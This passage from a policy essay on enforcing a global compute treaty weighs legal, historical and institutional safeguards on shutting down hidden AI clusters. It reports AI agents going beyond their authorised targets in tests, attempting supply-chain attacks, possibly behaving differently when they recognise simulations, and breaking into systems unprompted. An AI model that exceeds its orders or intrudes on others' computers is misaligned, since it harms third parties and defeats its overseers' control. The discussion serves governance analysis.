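OpenAI's own tests gave the opposite ranking. The company reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, based partly on a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in another OpenAI test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. These results and AISI's can all be correct, because each rate depends on the task, the instructions and the safeguards as well as the model. None of them is an estimate of how often an enforcement AI would exceed its orders.

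AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its September results, since a model may behave differently when it recognises that its targets are simulated. The tests also ran without filters, which probably made the rates higher than they would be for ordinary customers. But an AI that had to break into data centres would need those filters off, so in this respect the tests are closer to enforcement than to normal use.

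A perfect test score would also leave some doubt. If a model stays within its limits in all of 1,000 independent runs, its operators can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 0.3%, but only under the conditions tested. At a 0.3% failure rate, an AI that carried out the 2,000 attacks needed to destroy the world's stock of chips would exceed its orders about six times. The same rate would be excellent for a classifier, because inspectors could catch its mistakes.

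### A rival developer and the hidden cluster

Suppose a company has hidden the cluster of 10,000 chips from its own government, and a rival AI developer finds out. The rival's AI might have noticed the cooling towers in satellite images and matched them to sales records. The developer could give this evidence to the government, which could search the building, or it could tell its AI to break in and look for proof, corrupt the training run or damage the chips.

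In the United States, breaking into a cluster's systems would probably be a crime, even if the intruder only looked. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. It also forbids knowingly transmitting code that intentionally causes damage. Alston & Bird (2026), an American law firm, considers it clear that anyone who knowingly broke into another organisation's systems in these ways would violate the Act and similar state laws. The Act exempts lawfully authorised investigations by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but not companies that suspect a competitor. If the cluster's owner had broken a reporting law, the government would have grounds to act, but a rival company would not.

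The rival could not easily blame its AI. In August 2026, a federal appeals court held that when a customer has Perplexity's AI agent shop on Amazon, the customer, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains. The ruling concerned a preliminary injunction and may not settle the matter. It does little to protect a developer that uses its own agent, because that developer is also the user.

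The law is less clear if the rival only asked its AI to study public records and the AI broke in on its own. No court has decided how to measure intent when an AI causes an intrusion. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a company which deliberately disables safeguards while leaving a model connected to outside networks could be liable for recklessness. But the provision they rely on punishes recklessly causing damage after intentionally accessing a computer, so a prosecutor would still have to prove that the access was intentional. They also cite Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991.

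The cluster's owner could also sue. According to Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026), such suits would probably rest mainly on negligence, which becomes easier to argue as past incidents make new ones foreseeable. The law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap in Britain's 1990 computer misuse law over whether recklessly releasing a harmful system should be an offence.

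Apart from the legal issues, the rival would have a conflict of interest. Disabling the cluster would remove a competitor, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the rival had acted from fear of the model or for profit. A developer that planned to do this to every competitor would also cause the distrust and haste that Critch warned about.

If the hidden cluster were in another country, a private attack could involve both governments. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier thought that if a Chinese company's model had broken into Hugging Face, it would have caused an international crisis. If a Chinese company lost a cluster to an American developer's AI, the Chinese government might likewise doubt that the developer had acted without Washington's approval.

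## How could the power to enforce be shared, limited and ended?

A public authority would have a better claim than a rival company to decide when to disable a cluster, but it would also have far more power to misuse. A body that could shut down any large cluster in the world could approve its own members' training runs while refusing similar ones elsewhere. Inspectors looking for forbidden training could also collect information about dissidents or foreign businesses. Once the danger had passed, the people running the system might find reasons to keep it.

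### The black-ball argument

The best-known argument for accepting power on this scale comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and he attributes this to luck. An atomic bomb, for example, requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If a student could have built one from glass, metal and a battery, governments could not have kept the secret for long or removed the materials, and a few people willing to destroy cities could have ruined the world.

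His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing forbidden things, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

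He proposes two general remedies. Preventive policing would let a state stop almost any individual before they acted, and global governance would make states cooperate on the most serious matters. Some technologies would require both, because one state that refused to watch its citizens could endanger everyone else. To show how far policing might go, he imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI classifies what each person is doing, and officers review anything suspicious and can send a drone or the police.

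Bostrom does not recommend building such a surveillance system. He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question and leaves most of the arguments against surveillance for others to weigh. He does say the system could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views and make people afraid to say anything unusual. A world government that fell to a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. But he thinks waiting is risky too, because the system would take years to build and a dangerous discovery could spread within days. Building it early and leaving it mostly unused would risk what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". To reduce that risk, he suggests requiring several independent parties to approve each use and showing officials only the information they need.

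The compute needed for a dangerous training run is currently hard to obtain, like uranium. But if better training methods made such runs possible on consumer computers, a government that wanted to prevent every one would have to monitor people in their homes.

### Replies to Bostrom

The economist Robin Hanson replied to an early version of the paper in a 2018 post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He argued that anyone looking for new reasons to strengthen government should look equally hard for new dangers of doing so. He also said he had seen no data showing that small groups can do more harm than they used to with guns, germs or hacking. He cited Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's, who found that nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles have about the same killing power per dollar and that the heavier weapons need large support teams. This is good evidence against the claim that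 the danger has been rising, but weaker evidence against a hypothesis about technologies that nobody has invented yet.

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, are more concerned with how governments use fear. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its provisions still support much of the American surveillance network. Cremer and Kemp call this kind of use of emergency powers to reassert authority the "Stomp Reflex". They cite a study that found natural disasters killed more people where governments used more emergency provisions, after allowing for the severity of the disaster. The study does not prove that the provisions caused the deaths, since governments that rely on them may also prepare badly.

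Cremer and Kemp add that there is little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States, and that those who create the greatest dangers often control the surveillance. The second objection applies directly to a compute treaty led by the United States and China, where most of the leading AI developers are. But they also think researchers have dismissed bans on dangerous technologies too quickly, and they credit a 1976 convention with curtailing research on weather as a weapon. Their argument is therefore stronger against mass surveillance than against a ban on large training runs, although somebody would still have to enforce the ban.

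Claims to protect humanity can also hide whose interests a policy serves. Hobson and Corry (2023) argue in *Existential security* that whoever defines a danger to humanity also gets to choose the emergency measures, which may serve a global elite and the existing ranking of states. They distinguish a threat, which is direct and close, from a risk, which may be distant and uncertain. Unlike a mandate over clusters above a stated size, a mandate to remove every risk to humanity has no obvious limit, because officials can find risks almost anywhere.

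A system of control might also attract or create the people it was meant to stop. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *on the vulnerable world hypothesis*, tentatively suggests that if surveillance blocked every other route to a catastrophe, anyone who wanted to cause one would look for a job running the surveillance. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that totalitarian rule turns some people against humanity. He names the effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel cannot show how common such people are, but if Ćirković is right, a more oppressive system would create more of them.

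### Would uncontrolled superintelligence be worse for freedom?

Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse the powers in their draft treaty, but argue that the present course is much more likely to end in authoritarian rule. They expect that a private company will probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. If the system obeyed those people, nobody might ever be able to remove them from power. Scher and colleagues also point out that the United States already carries out extensive surveillance and restricts the publication of nuclear research. To prevent abuse of new powers, they suggest shared control, narrow authority and transparency.

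Their comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is near and its makers can get it to obey. If nobody can build it for fifty years, the treaty would bring the dangers of central control long before it prevented any such dangers. If nobody can make it obey, the main danger is extinction. That is the drafters' chief reason for the treaty, but it has little to do with who would rule.

The treaty would also postpone the problem of concentrated power without solving it. One condition Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting the limits is a globally monitored project to develop AI. Whoever ran that project would control the only lawful route to superintelligence. If the executive council still consisted of the United States and China, those two governments could decide who ran it. They would answer to more people than a company's founders do, but most of the world would have no say.

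Safeguards that seem excessive for a short pause may be essential for a halt that could last for decades, because the risk of abuse adds up over time. If, to use an invented figure, there were a 1% chance each year that a government would capture the enforcement body and use it against its opponents, the risk would be about 5% over five years and 26% over thirty. If safeguards cut the yearly chance to 0.1%, the thirty-year risk would be about 3%.

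### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Governments first tried to share power over nuclear technology in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. Dean Acheson, the US under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, led a group that proposed an international authority to own the world's uranium mines and its most dangerous nuclear plants. The authority would spread the plants across many countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would be warned and would still have plants of their own.

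Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, added penalties and wanted no permanent member of the Security Council to be able to block them. He said "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The United States would give up its bombs in stages, but only once the system of control was working.

The Soviet Union had several reasons to refuse. The veto was its main protection in a Security Council where most members were friendly to the United States. The plan would also have let foreign managers and inspectors into Soviet mines and factories while the Americans still had their bombs. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, instead proposed that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, but the United States would not give up its bombs without inspections. In December, the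 UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet cooperation. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Stalin had already begun an urgent bomb programme, so he might have rejected any plan. Bostrom notes that most of the American project's scientists favoured proposals like Baruch's but had little influence by then. Talks about compute could easily revive the quarrel over who should give up an advantage first. American companies own most of the world's AI chips, so China might suspect that inspections that left those chips in place were meant to preserve the American lead.

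### Inspectors who cannot punish

The IAEA, which began work in 1957, has much less power than Baruch's authority would have had. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, each state without nuclear weapons makes an agreement with the agency that lets inspectors check that the state has not diverted nuclear material to weapons. If they find a breach, a board of 35 governments votes on it, and no member has a veto. The board can report the state to the Security Council, but it cannot impose sanctions or close a plant itself. The Council's five permanent members, which have vetoes, are also the only states that the treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons.

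This division protects states from the inspectors, who have no means of attacking anyone, but it protects the public less well from a state that cheats. The board reported North Korea to the Council in February 2003, and the Council took no binding action on the nuclear programme until after the country tested a bomb in October 2006. The Council moved faster on Iran, which the board reported in February 2006. It imposed sanctions that December because no permanent member objected.

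Separating inspection from punishment also can't stop a state from acting alone. On 12 June 2025, the board found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, but postponed a report to the Council. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day.

The agency's work also shows the limits of a narrow mandate. Before 1991, its inspectors in Iraq looked mainly at sites the government had declared and missed the secret programme. In 1997 the board approved an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, including to undeclared places, but each state decides whether to accept it. An inspectorate that could visit only declared data centres would likewise miss a hidden cluster.

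### A veto that blocks abuse also protects violators

In this example, which uses invented numbers, five states run an enforcement body. Each state independently has a 90% chance of approving a justified shutdown and a 10% chance of approving an unjustified one. The last column assumes that the shutdown is justified but targets one of the five states, which always votes against it.

| Approvals needed | Justified shutdown goes ahead | Unjustified shutdown goes ahead | Justified shutdown of a member's cluster goes ahead |
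|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | Over 99.9% | 41% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 of 5 | 99% | 0.9% | 95% |
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 0.001% | Never |

Requiring approval from three of the five states looks best, but that result depends on the states judging independently. Three allies could use the body against the other two. The Soviet Union feared something similar in 1946. A unanimity rule would prevent this, but it would also let a state that cheats block enforcement against itself. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, after the United States and its allies had accused Russia of buying North Korean weapons in breach of those sanctions.

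When an action needs every member's approval, a deadlock blocks it. This can prevent an airstrike, but it can also prevent an inspection and let the accused state keep its secret. The draft compute treaty requires consensus for surprise inspections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection that one member demands of another goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's 41-member council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. No member had demanded such an inspection by 2025, so removing a veto does not guarantee that governments will use the procedure.

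The Security Council applied a similar idea to Iran in 2015. Under Resolution 2231, any of several states could complain that Iran had broken its nuclear agreement. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a permanent member could use its veto to bring the sanctions back but not to block them. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the Council did not vote to keep the sanctions lifted. Russia and China, which would probably have vetoed new sanctions, said that the return of the old ones had no legal force. The procedure prevented them from vetoing the sanctions but could not make them apply them.

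### What safeguards cost in speed

Other safeguards also trade protection against delay, though some cost almost no time.

| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| A mandate over large clusters only | Searches of homes and personal files | None, until smaller clusters become dangerous and members have to widen the mandate |
| A quorum | Abuse by one state | Hours or days, or no action at all after a deadlock |
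| A court's approval before action | Shutdowns on weak evidence | Days to months for a full hearing |
| A court's review afterwards | Long shutdowns without good reason | None before the shutdown |
| Published evidence | Invented accusations | Time to remove secrets, which may be impossible without exposing a spy |
| Compensation | Careless shutdowns | Almost none |
| Expiry dates | Powers that outlast the danger | None in an emergency, but a late renewal leaves a gap |

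The hidden cluster would need only 2.3 days to break the strict limit, which is too short for a full court hearing. A judge could approve a temporary stop within hours and hear the owner's case afterwards. If each chip earned $2 an hour, a ten-day stop would cost the owner $4.8 million, which the authority could repay. Destroying the chips would cost about $300 million, and the authority could not restore lost data or lives. The rules could therefore let officials switch off a cluster quickly but require court approval, a quorum and published evidence before they destroyed it. A shutdown order works only if the owner or the host state obeys it, or if the chips need a licence to keep running.

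Secret evidence is difficult for any court to handle. In October 2001, a Security Council committee listed the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi as a supporter of al-Qaeda, and the European Union froze his assets without showing him the evidence. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2008 that this had violated his right to defend himself. The Security Council appointed an ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the list, and the committee removed Kadi's name in 2012, eleven years after adding it. An independent reviewer with access to secret intelligence could examine requests from data centre owners in the same way, but only if the reviewer were appointed before the first case arose.

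### How a halt could end

Expiry dates do not always end emergency powers. Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 and required its members to decide after 25 years whether to prolong it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. This made the treaty more secure, but states without nuclear weapons lost a chance to demand disarmament in return for each renewal.

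Without an expiry date, one powerful state may be able to prolong a measure alone. In 1991, the Security Council said it would lift its ban on Iraqi exports once it agreed that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction. Any permanent member could veto that decision. In 1997, US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. The sanctions lasted until May 2003, after the American-led invasion. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, although it had obstructed inspectors for years. By contrast, the Council limited its 2000 arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea to 12 months, and the embargo ended on time.

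Under the draft compute treaty, a limit could be permanently relaxed only if both the United States and China agreed, so either could prolong the halt. If the limits instead expired every five years unless both governments renewed them, either could end the halt by refusing. A larger council could avoid both problems by requiring a two-thirds vote to renew the limits, but the two powers would have to give up their vetoes.

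Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the limits besides the monitored project. Researchers would need a years-long record of solving alignment problems, and experts would have to agree that the methods work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on the misuse and spread of AI. Scher and colleagues add that leaders might require progress on unemployment and the concentration of power. A longer list makes it easier for a government that benefits from the halt to say that some condition hasn't been met.

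Someone also has to judge whether the conditions hold. The treaty's technical staff would lose their jobs if it ended, and AI companies would gain a market, so neither should have the deciding vote. A panel of scientists with no stake in the result could publish its findings, and the treaty could require the council to respond within a fixed time. But the panel would lack important evidence, because the limits would forbid training the stronger systems on which researchers most need to test their methods.

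The council could raise the limit in steps to obtain that evidence. Three tenfold increases, two years apart, would take the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP in four years, and the council could stop if a new model behaved dangerously. The council would have to keep its inspectors and its power to shut down clusters throughout. At the end, chipmakers would also need to issue firmware that no longer required a licence, or the signatories could still switch off the world's AI chips after the treaty had expired.
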